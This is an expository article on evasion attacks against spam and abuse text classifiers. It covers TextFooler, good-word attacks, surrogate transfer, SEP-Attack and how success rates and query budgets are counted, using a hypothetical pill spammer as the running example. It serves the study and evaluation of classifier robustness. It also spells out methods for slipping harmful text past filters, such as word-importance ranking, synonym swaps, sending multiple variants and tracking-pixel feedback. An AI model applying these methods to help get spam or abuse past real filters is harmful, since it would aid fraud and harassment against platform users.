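# Zero-query attacks on text classifiers and realistic query limits in spam and abuse detection

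## Text classifiers, evasion and the role of queries

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, and forums and social networks use them to find advertising, fraud, threats and harassment in users' posts. People who send such material have a reason to word it so that the classifier lets it through. In many published methods for doing so, the attacker submits one version after another, using the result of each to adjust the next. In a zero-query attack, the first text that reaches the classifier is the attack itself. How much this handicaps the attacker depends on how the classifier turns a text into a decision and how much of that decision the sender can observe.

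### From a text to a decision

The open-source email filter SpamAssassin runs a list of tests on each message. Each test has a value, which can be negative. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the filter adds up the values of all the tests that match and declares the message spam if the sum reaches a threshold, which is 5.0 by default. The SpamAssassin manual calls that setting "quite aggressive" and advises internet providers to choose something like 8.0 or 10.0.

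A higher threshold lets more spam through. Operators accept this because, according to *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, marking a legitimate message as spam is a much more serious error for most people than letting a spam message into the inbox. Harmful messages that score just under the threshold therefore get through, and the attacker tries to get a message into that range.

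Newer classifiers replace hand-written tests with a model trained on labelled examples. The model gives the whole text a score, often between 0 and 1, for its confidence that the text is bad. The threshold works as before, but an outsider cannot look up how much a given word adds to the score, because nobody wrote it down.

On large platforms, a score can lead to several actions. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two separate systems. A model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and enforcement software then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software may remove a post when a violation is nearly certain, and it passes less certain cases to reviewers. Meta's *How technology detects violations* reports that most removals happen automatically, often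 before anyone has seen the post.

### One post on its way through

Suppose someone opens an account on a gardening forum and two hours later posts 40 words praising a slimming pill, with a link to a shop. Some of the forum's defences don't depend on those words. Stack Overflow's *How does spam protection work on Stack Exchange* (2020) explains that the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites first blocks certain internet addresses, and that the operator can also shut out visitors who use the anonymity network Tor. A program named SpamRam judges the new post only after these checks. Discourse's *Tips for Preventing Spam*, a guide for people who run forums on its software, describes a setting that holds every post for approval, whatever its wording, unless the author belongs to a chosen group. Email filters have similar tools, such as the lists of unwanted senders and link domains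 described in the SpamAssassin manual.

Suppose also that the post passes the address checks and that the forum adds up points as SpamAssassin does, with a threshold of 5.0. The values below are invented.

| Post | Wording | Link | Account | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, new account | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6.7 | hidden |
| New wording, new account | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | published |
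| New wording, link on a blocklist | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | hidden |
| Original wording, trusted account | 4.2 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 3.7 | published |

Research on text attacks mostly considers only a message's wording. Wording that gets past a text model in the laboratory may still fail on the forum if the post contains a suspicious link. A post may also be published even though the text model catches its wording, because the account has three years of good history.

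The poster never sees the 6.7. If the forum rejects the post, the poster usually gets an error message. If the forum hides it, the poster may get a notice that it awaits approval, or may still see it in its usual place while nobody else does. An account warning is unmistakable but carries a penalty. Email senders often learn even less, because a message in the recipient's spam folder looks to the sender like a delivered one.

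### What counts as evasion

NIST (2025), the United States government's standards institute, defines evasion as an attack that modifies the input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. NIST dates early known instances to 1988, with work by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when two groups of researchers demonstrated evasion of linear spam filters. Similar work on image recognition made the subject popular years later. In spam and abuse detection, an attacker changes a harmful text to get it past the target, which is the deployed classifier. Evasion there also requires that people still read the same message.

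An attacker has to get a text past the filter while keeping the message it was written to deliver. An empty post would pass most filters but advertise nothing. Images are easier to alter without losing their content, because a program can shift thousands of pixels by amounts too small for anyone to notice. In text, replacing even one word is a visible change and may alter the meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) therefore sets three conditions for an altered text: people should still put it in the same category, it should keep its meaning, and it should read naturally. A spammer can neglect the last condition, since a clumsy advertisement can still sell, but must preserve the meaning and the link.

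Published attacks often fail to preserve a text's meaning. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative after five different attacks had altered the wording. For short reviews, the volunteers' answers matched the original verdict in 62.8 to 70.4 percent of cases, depending on the attack, where guessing would give about 50 percent. For long reviews, they matched in 86.9 to 90.6 percent of cases for four of the attacks and 64.4 percent for the weakest. The language model GPT-4o classified 91.5 percent of the unaltered short reviews correctly, but at most 66.2 percent of the altered ones. Many of the altered texts fooled the classifier because they were no longer clearly positive or negative.

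The standard measure, the attack success rate, is the share of texts correctly caught before the attack that pass after it. If a filter catches 900 of 1,000 spam messages, and still catches 300 of those 900 after they are altered, the rate is 600 out of 900, or 67 percent. The 100 messages that slipped through unaltered do not count. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, found the same convention there. The rate does not measure whether the altered texts keep their meaning. Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 93.6 percent on short reviews at the budget they used for the human test. If only the 70.4 percent that volunteers read correctly count as evasion, the rate drops to about 66 percent. This estimate is crude because people also misjudge some unaltered reviews, but the gap is too large to ignore.

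### What the attacker knows

White-box attackers know the most about their target. They have the model, including its parameters and training data, and can calculate which words raise the score without sending any queries. The main reason to study such attackers, as NIST explains, is to learn how a system performs in the worst case. Few outsiders know this much about a commercial service. SpamAssassin is a partial exception, because anyone can download its rules and their default values, though not a particular operator's changes to them.

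All other attackers work on a black box, meaning that they cannot see the target's code, parameters or training process. They may still be able to send queries. A query is a text that the attacker submits to the target and whose outcome the attacker can observe and use to write the next one.

A score is the most informative answer to a query because the attacker can see whether the latest change helped, even if the text still fails to evade the classifier. Papers on text often call this the soft-label setting, as *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) does. Suya and colleagues separate services that return a score for every category from those that return only the highest few. This distinction rarely matters for a filter with two categories, because its scores for "spam" and "not spam" usually add up to one.

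Attackers with less access get only the classifier's decision, called a hard label, so they can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Researchers disagree about how common this is among commercial interfaces. Guo and colleagues write that most provide no confidence scores, while Suya and colleagues write that most return scores for a few likely categories. Both mean interfaces that developers call from their own programs. Someone who posts on a forum gets a hard label at best, and an unreliable one if the forum hides posts without telling the poster.

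The attacker at the bottom of the scale can make no queries at all. Suya and colleagues call this "no interactive access" and consider it the hardest setting. Their example is a malware author who has to get past a victim's detection software without being able to test anything on it first. Such an attacker can still experiment privately on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, or rely on general rules for rewriting text. NIST's definition of a black-box attack covers both this attacker and one who may submit thousands of test texts, so readers cannot tell from the label "black-box" alone which of them a paper's results describe.

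### Counting the queries of a word-substitution attack

The attack that Jin and colleagues published, TextFooler, is a standard point of comparison for text attacks that use scores. It has two stages.

The program begins by finding the words that matter. It deletes one word from the text, submits the rest, and notes how far the score has moved. In symbols, if *F(X)* is the target's confidence that the text *X* is spam, the importance of the word *w* is

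*I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)*

A word's importance is how much the score falls when the word is removed. If the slimming post scores 0.93, and 0.71 without one particular word, that word has an importance of 0.22. The full formula adds a bonus if removing the word changes the decision. The program calculates every word's importance, sorts the words by it, and drops function words such as "the".

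It then replaces words, starting with the most important. For each word, it lists up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those of the same part of speech, and discards any that would change the sentence's meaning too much. It submits a version of the text with each remaining candidate. If any version passes, the program picks the passing version closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowered the score most and moves to the next word.

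For the 40-word post, the first stage takes 40 queries, one for each deleted word. If five words then need replacing, and each has 10 candidates, the second stage takes another 50. The total is 90, plus one query for the starting score.

Jin and colleagues ran the TextFooler attack on news items averaging 43 words and needed an average of 228, 273 and 357 queries for three target models. The attack needed the most queries against BERT, a language model from Google, and reduced its accuracy from 94.2 percent to 12.5 percent, a success rate of 87 percent. Longer texts needed more queries, with averages from 3,343 to 4,403 for articles of 885 words.

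The ranking stage fails with hard labels because deleting one word from an obviously bad post rarely changes the decision. The hard-label attacks that Guo and colleagues compared instead swap words for random synonyms until the text passes, however badly it reads, then use the rest of their allowed queries to bring it back towards the original. This can take surprisingly few queries. On 43-word news items, with BERT as the target, the success rate was 78 percent with 100 queries and 88 percent with 300. TextFooler reached 16 and 56 percent with the same numbers of queries, even though it received scores. But the quick attacks make the text worse to read. With 100 queries, the four older hard-label methods changed between 25 and 39 percent of the words, while LBA, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, changed 14 percent.

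Methods similar to those used on classifiers of news items and film reviews have also worked against spam classifiers. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, cite the results of DeepWordBug, an attack that uses the target's scores to choose words and then alters characters inside them. It cut a classifier's accuracy on a well-known collection of spam and ordinary email from 99 to 40 percent.

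In all these experiments, the target answered every query and never reacted to the series of queries. The query counts are small by research standards, since NIST describes attacks that typically need fewer than 1,000 queries as relatively economical. *SEP-Attack* (2026) argues, by contrast, that query-based attacks need more queries than an attacker can readily make in real applications. Guo and colleagues cite the expense and the risk that sending many similar inputs exposes the attacker.

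On the gardening forum, 90 queries would mean 90 posts about the same pill, most of them only a few words apart, from a two-hour-old account. Stack Overflow (2026) describes a tool that compares each new post with recently removed spam. The tool turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction, which is called cosine similarity. TextFooler uses the same kind of measure to keep its versions close to the original. This preserves the message but also makes the versions easy to recognise as a group, so an attacker who sent 90 of them to a live service would probably be noticed.

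## What zero-query means and what must be counted

An attacker who sends no test posts gives the gardening forum no series of similar texts to detect. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which proposes catching attackers by their history of queries to an image classifier, acknowledges that its defence can't stop zero-query attacks. But "zero" limits only the number of queries. A zero-query attacker may have anything from a dictionary to the target's training data, and some send ten texts in the hope that at least one gets through.

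### Query access and the attacker's data

Suya and colleagues sort black-box attacks along four dimensions: query access, the detail of the feedback, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's initial data. They define query access as the ability to query the target before sending the final adversarial input, so the final submission doesn't count as a query. An attacker without query access has "no interactive access", which is the zero-query case.

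The feedback dimension covers the kinds of answer described earlier, from a hard label to a full set of scores. A zero-query attacker gets no answers, so this dimension does not apply and only the data remains.

Quality means how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data. The overlap is complete if both come from the same source, partial if they share some kinds of text or some categories, and absent otherwise. Suya and colleagues compare kinds of data rather than individual items, so two samples of posts from the same forum overlap completely even if they have no posts in common. Quantity means whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful surrogate model, but the survey gives no threshold. An attacker who downloads a ready-made model may have no data, in which case Suya and colleagues judge the data used to train that model.

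The seller of slimming pills can easily find public collections of spam, but not the posts that this forum's moderators have removed. The seller therefore has plenty of data, but it is an imperfect match for the target's. Suya and colleagues say this situation may be the most relevant in practice, yet they found no attack that assumed it. The zero-query attacks they surveyed most often relied on a ready-made model trained on data much like the target's.

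Their survey covers only image classifiers. They warn that little evidence supports choosing attacks on malware detectors by how well the same attacks work on images. The four dimensions apply equally well to text, but the survey doesn't show which kinds of text attack researchers have neglected.

### Passive and active good word attacks

Spam researchers distinguished attacks with feedback from attacks without it long before that survey. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate email to an otherwise unchanged message. In a passive attack, now called a zero-query attack, the spammer picks the words without any feedback from the filter. In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages and learns whether the filter labels them as spam.

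Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, which weighs each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which adjusts the weights of all words together to fit the labels. Both add up the weights of the words in a message, much as SpamAssassin adds up the values of its tests.

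To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median caught spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Added words whose weights total −1 therefore get half of the caught spam through, which is an attack success rate of 50 percent. If *w* is the average weight of the words on a spammer's list, the number of words needed is

*n = −1 / w*

The attack would need 100 words if each lowered the score by 0.01. The published figures for passive attacks come from this calculation, not from sending altered messages through a filter.

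Random dictionary words had a positive average weight, so they made a message look more like spam. Lowd and Meek note that this was probably because many spammers were already padding their messages with random words. The most frequent words of ordinary English helped, but a spammer would have needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the word list. Words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked much better. The table compares the best passive result with two active attacks.

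| Attack | Words added, naive Bayes | Queries | Words added, maximum entropy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Both active attacks need only hard labels. The program starts with a legitimate message and changes it word by word into a spam message until the label changes. This gives it two messages that differ by one word and lie on either side of the threshold. It then adds each dictionary word in turn to the message that the filter barely catches, and counts the word as good if the message passes. The attack that uses fewer queries stops when it has enough good words, while the other makes further comparisons to find the strongest ones.

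Without queries, an attacker must add more words to a message to get past the maximum entropy filter than to get past naive Bayes. An attacker who can send queries needs far fewer words for the maximum entropy filter than for naive Bayes, because it gives some words very large weights and testing will reveal them. An operator who tested only attacks without queries would therefore have picked the filter that is weaker against attacks with them.

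The passive figures also somewhat understate how many words an attacker would need, because Lowd and Meek tried four sources of ordinary English and the table gives only the best one for each filter. Reuters news articles worked best against naive Bayes, with 112 words, but 735 words from that source would have been needed against the maximum entropy filter. Usenet discussion groups worked best against maximum entropy, with 149 words, but naive Bayes would have required 257. A spammer with no feedback can't know which source suits the target. Averaged over the four sources, the requirement is about 165 words for naive Bayes and 361 for maximum entropy.

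The imagined spammer still had useful data. Lowd and Meek took their spam from a public archive for April 2004, the last month covered by the filters' training data. They assumed that private email would be hard to get, so they used news articles and discussion groups instead. This comes close to the plentiful but imperfect data that Suya and colleagues found missing from work on images.

### Later definitions for neural classifiers

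Papers on newer text classifiers use several names for the assumption. *Learning to Attack* (2020) divides text attacks by their access to the target into gradient-based, score-based, decision-based and "blind" attacks. Blind attacks use neither the target's scores nor its decisions. Other papers use the terms "zero-query" or "hard black-box", and they don't all rule out the same things.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (*SemAttack*, 2022) describe a "zero-query setting" in which the attacker has no access to the target during the attack phase. They altered texts to fool a BERT model that they controlled completely, then gave the same texts to other models. The models had to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The best version of the attack succeeded on 90.5 percent of texts against the largest target and on 71.4 percent against a model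 trained to resist such attacks.

These rates are high, but Wang and colleagues trained the surrogate and all the targets on the same collection of sentence pairs. In Suya and colleagues' terms, the attacker had no query access and complete data overlap. Someone attacking a commercial spam filter would be very unlikely to have such overlap.

An attack that makes no queries "during the attack phase" may still have needed them earlier. In a separate experiment, which they call black-box and not zero-query, Wang and colleagues trained a surrogate to imitate the target's answers. The attacker can then write any number of texts without contacting the target again, but collecting the answers took queries. Such an attack isn't zero-query under the definition used here, which counts every query before the final submission.

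*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) sets stricter terms. In its "hard black-box setting", the attacker has no access to the target's answers, internal workings or training data, and generates one altered text for a single attempt. Na and colleagues trained the target and the surrogate on different, independently gathered spam collections. On the two collections, 5.1 and 0.7 percent of the texts got through. The stricter terms may not be the only reason these rates are so far below the 90.5 percent of Wang and colleagues, since the tasks and attack methods also differ. But a reader who knew only that both papers used "no queries" would expect much closer rates.

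### What the attacker may still know

Even the strict setting assumes that the attacker knows what the target classifier is for, which Na and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. For a forum, the assumption is mild, because anyone can guess that it filters advertising and can probably confirm this in its rules. The exact categories are harder to guess. One operator may have a single category for spam, while another separates advertising, fraud and low-quality posts and sets a different threshold for each. A seller who trains a surrogate on "spam" and "not spam" may produce a post that the second operator's classifier no longer flags as advertising but does flag as fraud.

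The attacker may also know that the target catches a particular text. Published success rates depend on this knowledge because they leave out texts that pass unaltered. A researcher with a copy of the target can get it by running the original texts through that copy first. A real spammer can get it only by sending a text and learning what happened to it, which already yields one hard label.

A spammer without this knowledge has to alter every message. Take the filter from the earlier example, which catches 900 of 1,000 spam messages. An attack with a 5 percent success rate gets 45 of the 900 through. But the alterations may also cause the filter to catch some of the 100 messages that would have passed unaltered, as random dictionary words did for Lowd and Meek. Suppose it now catches 30 of those 100. Then 115 messages get through in total, a gain of 15 rather than 45. If it catches 60 of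 them, only 85 get through, fewer than if the spammer had changed nothing. The attack success rate is 5 percent in both cases. Anyone testing a classifier against zero-query attacks should therefore also report how many of the harmful texts, including those the classifier originally missed, pass before and after the alterations.

In the most restrictive case, *No Query, No Access* (2025) presents an attack that uses no queries or training data, only the texts to be altered.

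### One text or the best of several

The definition of a zero-query attack sets no limit on final submissions. Suppose that a rewritten post about the slimming pills has a 5 percent chance of passing, which is roughly what Na and colleagues measured on the easier of their two spam collections. If the seller sends ten posts whose chances are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or 0.599. At least one passes with probability

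*1 − 0.95^10 = 0.401*

or about 40 percent. For *K* independent texts that each pass with probability *p*, the formula is *1 − (1 − p)^K*. With 100 texts, success is almost certain, and the seller still hasn't made a single query.

The weak point is the assumption that the attempts are independent. Most classifiers give the same text the same answer every time, so the 5 percent reflects the seller's ignorance of how the filter works rather than randomness in the filter. Sending the identical post ten times would leave the chance of success at 5 percent. Ten variants of one post lie somewhere between ten identical posts and ten independent ones, because they advertise the same product and contain the same link. They also tend to come from the same surrogate or rewriting rule, so if the surrogate is wrong about the target, all ten share the mistake.

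A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose in nine cases out of ten, the filter recognises the pill advertisement by something that no rewording removes, so every variant fails. In the remaining case, each variant has an even chance of passing. A single variant then passes with probability 0.1 × 0.5, again 5 percent. At least one of ten variants passes with probability 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^10), just under 10 percent.

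| Texts sent | Independent texts | Variants in the model above | Identical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Most of the benefit of variants comes from the first few extra texts. Beyond ten, the seller gains practically nothing without a different message or link.

Earlier submissions can also make later ones less likely to succeed. If users report the first few posts and the operator retrains the filter on them, the filter is more likely to catch later variants. An experiment that sends ten posts within a minute therefore tests something different from one that sends ten over a month. Lowd and Meek tested the effect of retraining with the word lists from the active attack that needed fewer queries. With these lists, the naive Bayes filter caught 62.5 percent less spam and the maximum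 entropy filter caught 99.8 percent less. After retraining on messages that contained such words, both filters caught as much attacked spam as they had caught before the attack.

Papers count success differently. *SEP-Attack* declares success if any of *K* selected texts fools the target, whereas Na and colleagues allow their own method one text and one attempt, and give the older methods in their comparison ten queries each. A best-of-ten rate can't be converted into a first-attempt rate without knowing how the outcomes are correlated, but it does set limits on the average pass rate per text. If a paper reports 40 percent for the best of ten, the average text passes 4 percent of the time if exactly one text passes in each successful attack, and 40 percent of the time if all ten pass together.

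The right measure depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to get one threat past a filter needs only one success, so the best of *K* is a good measure if the account survives the failures. A bulk spammer cares about how many messages are delivered. Ten texts with a 5 percent chance each yield 0.5 successes on average, whether or not their outcomes are independent. Sending more variants raises the spammer's total, but the share of messages that arrive stays at 5 percent.

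An attacker who may send only one text has to choose it using a surrogate, which is a poor guide. Suya and colleagues followed 11 attacks on image classifiers step by step. The attacks soon fooled the local models in every case, while their success against the target was still low and rising. Against one target trained to resist attacks, success peaked after about ten steps, although the attack kept improving on the local models. The attacker cannot see how candidates do on the target, so if many look perfect on the surrogate and only a few would get past the target, picking one of those few is largely a guess. If a researcher tries all the candidates on the target and reports the best, the result is a best-of-*K* rate, even if the description of the attack mentions only one text.

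### Zero queries and zero feedback

Lowd and Meek define passive attacks as those without feedback and active attacks as those that use test messages. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) summarises their active attacks as requiring feedback to the spammer. Test messages and feedback usually go together, but a spammer can get feedback without sending anything that is only a test. In an earlier proposal that Lowd and Meek describe, the spammer sends thousands of messages, each with a few random words added, finds out which ones the filter marked as spam, and reuses the words that worked. Each of those messages could be a genuine advertisement.

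A text is a query if its outcome helps the attacker write the next one, so a final submission can later become a query too. Suppose the pill seller writes a post on Monday without testing anything, which makes it a zero-query attack. On Tuesday the seller sees that the shop has had visitors from the forum, concludes that the post got through, and bases the next one on it. Monday's post now counts as a query for Tuesday's attack, even if the seller didn't plan to use it that way.

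How much the seller learns depends on the number of recipients. Suppose that one recipient in 1,000 clicks on the link if the message gets through, that nobody clicks if it doesn't, and that the seller initially thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. If the message is sent to one person who doesn't click, the seller's estimate that it got through barely falls, from 50 percent to 49.97 percent. If it is sent to 10,000 people and nobody clicks, the seller can be almost certain that the filter caught it, because the probability that a delivered message would get no clicks is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. This assumes that one filter treats all 10,000 copies alike and that recipients act independently, which is only roughly true of real mailings.

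A click, reply or purchase from an ordinary reader is stronger evidence than silence, because it shows that at least one copy arrived. 150sec, an online publication, describes spammers who put an invisible image in each email, which the recipient's mail program fetches from the spammer's server when the recipient opens the message. If each version of the text uses a different image address, the spammer can see which versions people open. For a bulk mailer, such signals can come close to a hard label, although they arrive late and require a whole mailing.

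An experiment that measures zero-query attacks over several submissions has to keep such information out. The tester should finalize all ten texts before sending the first, and send all ten even if the third passes. Stopping at the first success doesn't change the best-of-ten rate, but it uses feedback and distorts the average share of texts that pass. If the tester rewrites the fourth text after seeing the first three fail, the experiment measures a hard-label attack with a small query budget.

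## Transferring text from a surrogate model

The pill seller could train a surrogate spam filter at home, run thousands of versions of the advertisement through it, and post one that the surrogate lets through. This works only if the text transfers, meaning it also fools the forum's filter. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) reported in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that this often happens, even between models with different architectures or training sets, as long as both perform the same task. How often text transfers depends heavily on what else the two models have in common.

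### Why a text that fools one model may fool another

In an invented example, two filters score messages by adding up word weights. One word weighs 1.2 in the first filter and 0.9 in the second, while its synonym weighs 0.1 and 0.2. Swapping the word for its synonym lowers the score by 1.1 in the first filter and 0.7 in the second. An attacker who sees only the first filter makes a swap that lowers the second filter's score too, because both learned from similar messages. If the synonym had been common in the second filter's spam and weighed 1.5 there, the same swap would have raised that filter's score.

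*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes the same effect for models in general. A model's gradient shows how its score responds to a small change in each part of the input. Attacks transfer better when the gradients of the surrogate and target point in similar directions, and when the target's gradients are large, because a small change to the input then has a large effect on the target's score.

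Models become similar in this sense largely through their training data. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, trained 63 models on a collection of film reviews and 63 on a collection of news items. They looked for synonym swaps that fooled nearly all the models, and measured how strongly each word was associated with each category in the training data. In the film reviews, "toilet" was associated with negative verdicts and "bathroom" with positive ones. The words' meanings don't explain this difference, so it is probably an accident of the collection, but any model trained on these reviews can learn it. A model trained on other reviews may not have this weakness.

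Adversarial text also transfers better when the two classifiers share a pretrained model. Many classifiers start from a public language model such as BERT, already trained on a huge amount of general text, and need only a little further training for their own task. Yuan and colleagues compared the BERT family with two older kinds of neural network: LSTMs, which process a text word by word, and CNNs, which detect short patterns of words. The table shows how many of the news items that fooled one model also fooled another.

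| Text written against | Fools an LSTM | Fools a CNN | Fools a BERT-family model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT-family model | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

An operator who switches from an LSTM to BERT therefore gains a good deal of protection against attackers with older surrogates, but much less against one who downloads a model related to BERT. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the older models rely on a few keywords, which an attacker can replace, while BERT gives weight to more of the text. The percentages cover only texts that fooled the surrogate. If an attack fools the surrogate with 80 percent of texts and 19 percent of those transfer, only about 15 percent of all the texts get past the target.

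### Discrete words and different tokenizers

An attack program can use the surrogate's gradient to calculate which way to shift each pixel of an image, and the target receives the same grid of pixels. In text, the program has to replace a word with one from a short list, and the substitute that works best on the surrogate may have no effect on the target.

The surrogate and target models may use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into the pieces a model processes. A word-based tokenizer keeps "classifier" whole, another might split it into "class" and "ifier", and a character-based one splits it into ten letters. A one-letter misspelling may therefore turn the word into an unknown item for a word-based model, while a character-based model still receives nine of the ten original letters.

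Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by varying one property of the models at a time. Their baseline was the transfer rate between two copies of a model that differed only in their random starting values. With an attack that replaces words one after another, a different tokenization lowered the rate on news items by 28.6 percentage points on average, a different architecture by 19.7, different word representations by 8.5, and a different number of layers by 6.6. With a second attack, which uses a genetic algorithm to generate altered texts, the order was the same but the losses were only 3.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 points. The attacker's search method therefore matters as well as the choice of surrogate.

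The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* concluded that text attacks lost much of their effect on any model or data other than those they were made for. Later attacks mostly replace whole words with synonyms, which every tokenizer can process, and use several surrogate models at once.

### Earlier attacks with several surrogates

A text that fools four different models is less likely to exploit a quirk of one surrogate and more likely to exploit something the models have in common, which the target may share. *Ensemble transfer attack targeting text classification systems* (2022) applied this idea to TextFooler, the word-substitution attack described earlier, by looking for texts that fool several models at once. On film reviews, 71.64 percent of these texts fooled the target, compared with 19.01 percent when the only surrogate was a CNN,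 24.29 percent when it was an LSTM and 44.96 percent when it was BERT.

Yuan and colleagues used their surrogates to derive general word-replacement rules, called HAWR. For each word in the training texts and each permitted synonym, their program substitutes the synonym and records how far the average output of six models moves away from the correct category. It then averages these shifts over all texts that contain the word. To attack a new text, the program applies the strongest matching rules until it has changed a set share of the words, without running any model or making any queries.

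With up to 30 percent of the words changed, the rules fooled the 63 models on an average of 69.0 percent of news items. A query-based attack with the same limit reached 69.1 percent but needed about 176 queries per text. Against the BERT family, the rules succeeded on only 33.0 percent. Yuan and colleagues derived the rules from the same training set that all the models had learned from, so the attacker in this experiment lacked only access to the target model.

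### How SEP-Attack writes its texts

In *SEP-Attack*, the attacker wants to give more weight to surrogates that resemble the target, but can't identify them without queries. The program therefore tries four different weightings. It generates many random lists, each with one weight between 0 and 1 per surrogate, and selects four using a determinantal point process, which is more likely to choose a set of lists the more they differ from each other.

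For each weighting, the program measures how firmly the surrogates still recognise a text:

*δ(X, y, w) = Σₙ wₙ · [Mₙ(X, y) − max Mₙ(X, y′)]*

*X* is the text, *y* is its correct category, and *w* is the list of weights, where *wₙ* is the weight of surrogate *n*. The sum runs over the *N* surrogates (four in the experiments). *Mₙ(X, y)* is the probability that surrogate *n* assigns to the correct category, and *max Mₙ(X, y′)* is the highest probability it assigns to any other category *y′*. The difference in brackets is positive if the surrogate classifies the text correctly and negative if it misclassifies it. The attacker wants *δ* as low as possible.

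Suppose that a spam post gets the following scores from four surrogates. The numbers are invented.

| Surrogate | Probability of spam | Difference | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

With the first weights, *δ* is 0.72 + 0.12 + 0.10 − 0.28 = 0.66, so the program still has a lot to change. With the second, it is −0.06, and the same post already counts as a narrow success. The two weightings lead the search to different texts.

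The program next ranks the words by deleting each in turn, as TextFooler does, but tests the deletions on the surrogates instead of the target. It then randomly samples an order in which important words tend to come first, and follows that order to replace each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with the synonym that gives the lowest *δ*.

Deleting a word also changes the context of its neighbours, which makes the ranking unreliable. SEP-Attack corrects for this by replacing more words than its limit allows and then restoring some. It replaces words until the distance from the original text exceeds 0.2, then restores them one at a time until the distance is within the limit of 0.15. The distance appears to be the share of words changed, so in a 100-word text the program would replace about 20 words and restore at least five. At each step of the restoration, it tries putting back each original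 word and keeps the change that leaves *δ* lowest.

Ten rounds of replacing and restoring for each of the four weightings give 40 candidates. The program then checks which candidates don't depend on one exact wording. It swaps a few of the changed words for their closest synonyms, one at a time, and averages *δ* over the resulting texts, weighting all surrogates equally. If the average stays low, many similar texts also fool the surrogates, so the candidate is more likely to fool an unknown model. The program sends the ten best candidates to the target.

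This last stage adds little. Removing it lowers the success rate on news items only from 58.8 to 58.4 percent. Replacing the varied weightings with purely random ones lowers it to 57.3 percent. Most of the attack's success must therefore come from the repeated replacing and restoring, and from having ten texts to submit.

### What SEP-Attack's success rates measure

The experiments used 500 texts from each of four collections. An attack with SEP-Attack, HAWR or the 2022 ensemble method counted as successful if any of ten submitted texts fooled the target. Query-based attacks had 100 queries per text. The table gives the success rates in percent with BERT as the target.

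| Texts | Best attack with 100 queries | 2022 ensemble attack | HAWR | SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 63.1 | 19.1 | 38.0 | 70.2 |
| News items (AG) | 40.5 | 12.7 | 22.4 | 58.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 45.9 | 27.5 | 42.7 | 93.0 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 45.4 | 37.4 | 25.9 | 99.1 |

The program writes all ten texts before it sends the first, so it uses no queries to write them, although the paper calls the ten submissions a query budget. The rates count an attack as a success if any of its ten texts passes, so the average text in the news test may have passed as rarely as 5.9 percent of the time.

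The comparison with query-based attacks is least informative for long texts, because on a review of several hundred words TextFooler uses up its 100 queries before replacing anything. It reached 7.1 percent on IMDB. On news items, the 40.5 percent in the table is also far below the 78 percent that Guo and colleagues reported for the same number of queries, though they set different limits on how much the attack could change.

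None of the four collections contains spam or abuse. Three contain reviews labelled positive or negative, and the fourth contains news items labelled with one of four topics. An attack on the news classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong topic, whereas a forum post reclassified from advertising to fraud is still caught. Reviews express their verdict largely in adjectives, which have many near-synonyms, but the pill seller has to keep the product's name and the link.

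Some of the published examples also change the meaning. In one film review, the program changed "good" performances to "adequate" ones and "engaging" to "implicate". The paper reports no test with human readers. Because the praise is now lukewarm, a reader might well agree with the classifier that the review is no longer positive.

The surrogates were probably trained on the same data as the target. The paper lists five models for each collection, attacks one using the other four, and does not mention separate training sets. For image classifiers, *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) avoids this overlap by collecting about two million new images for the surrogates.

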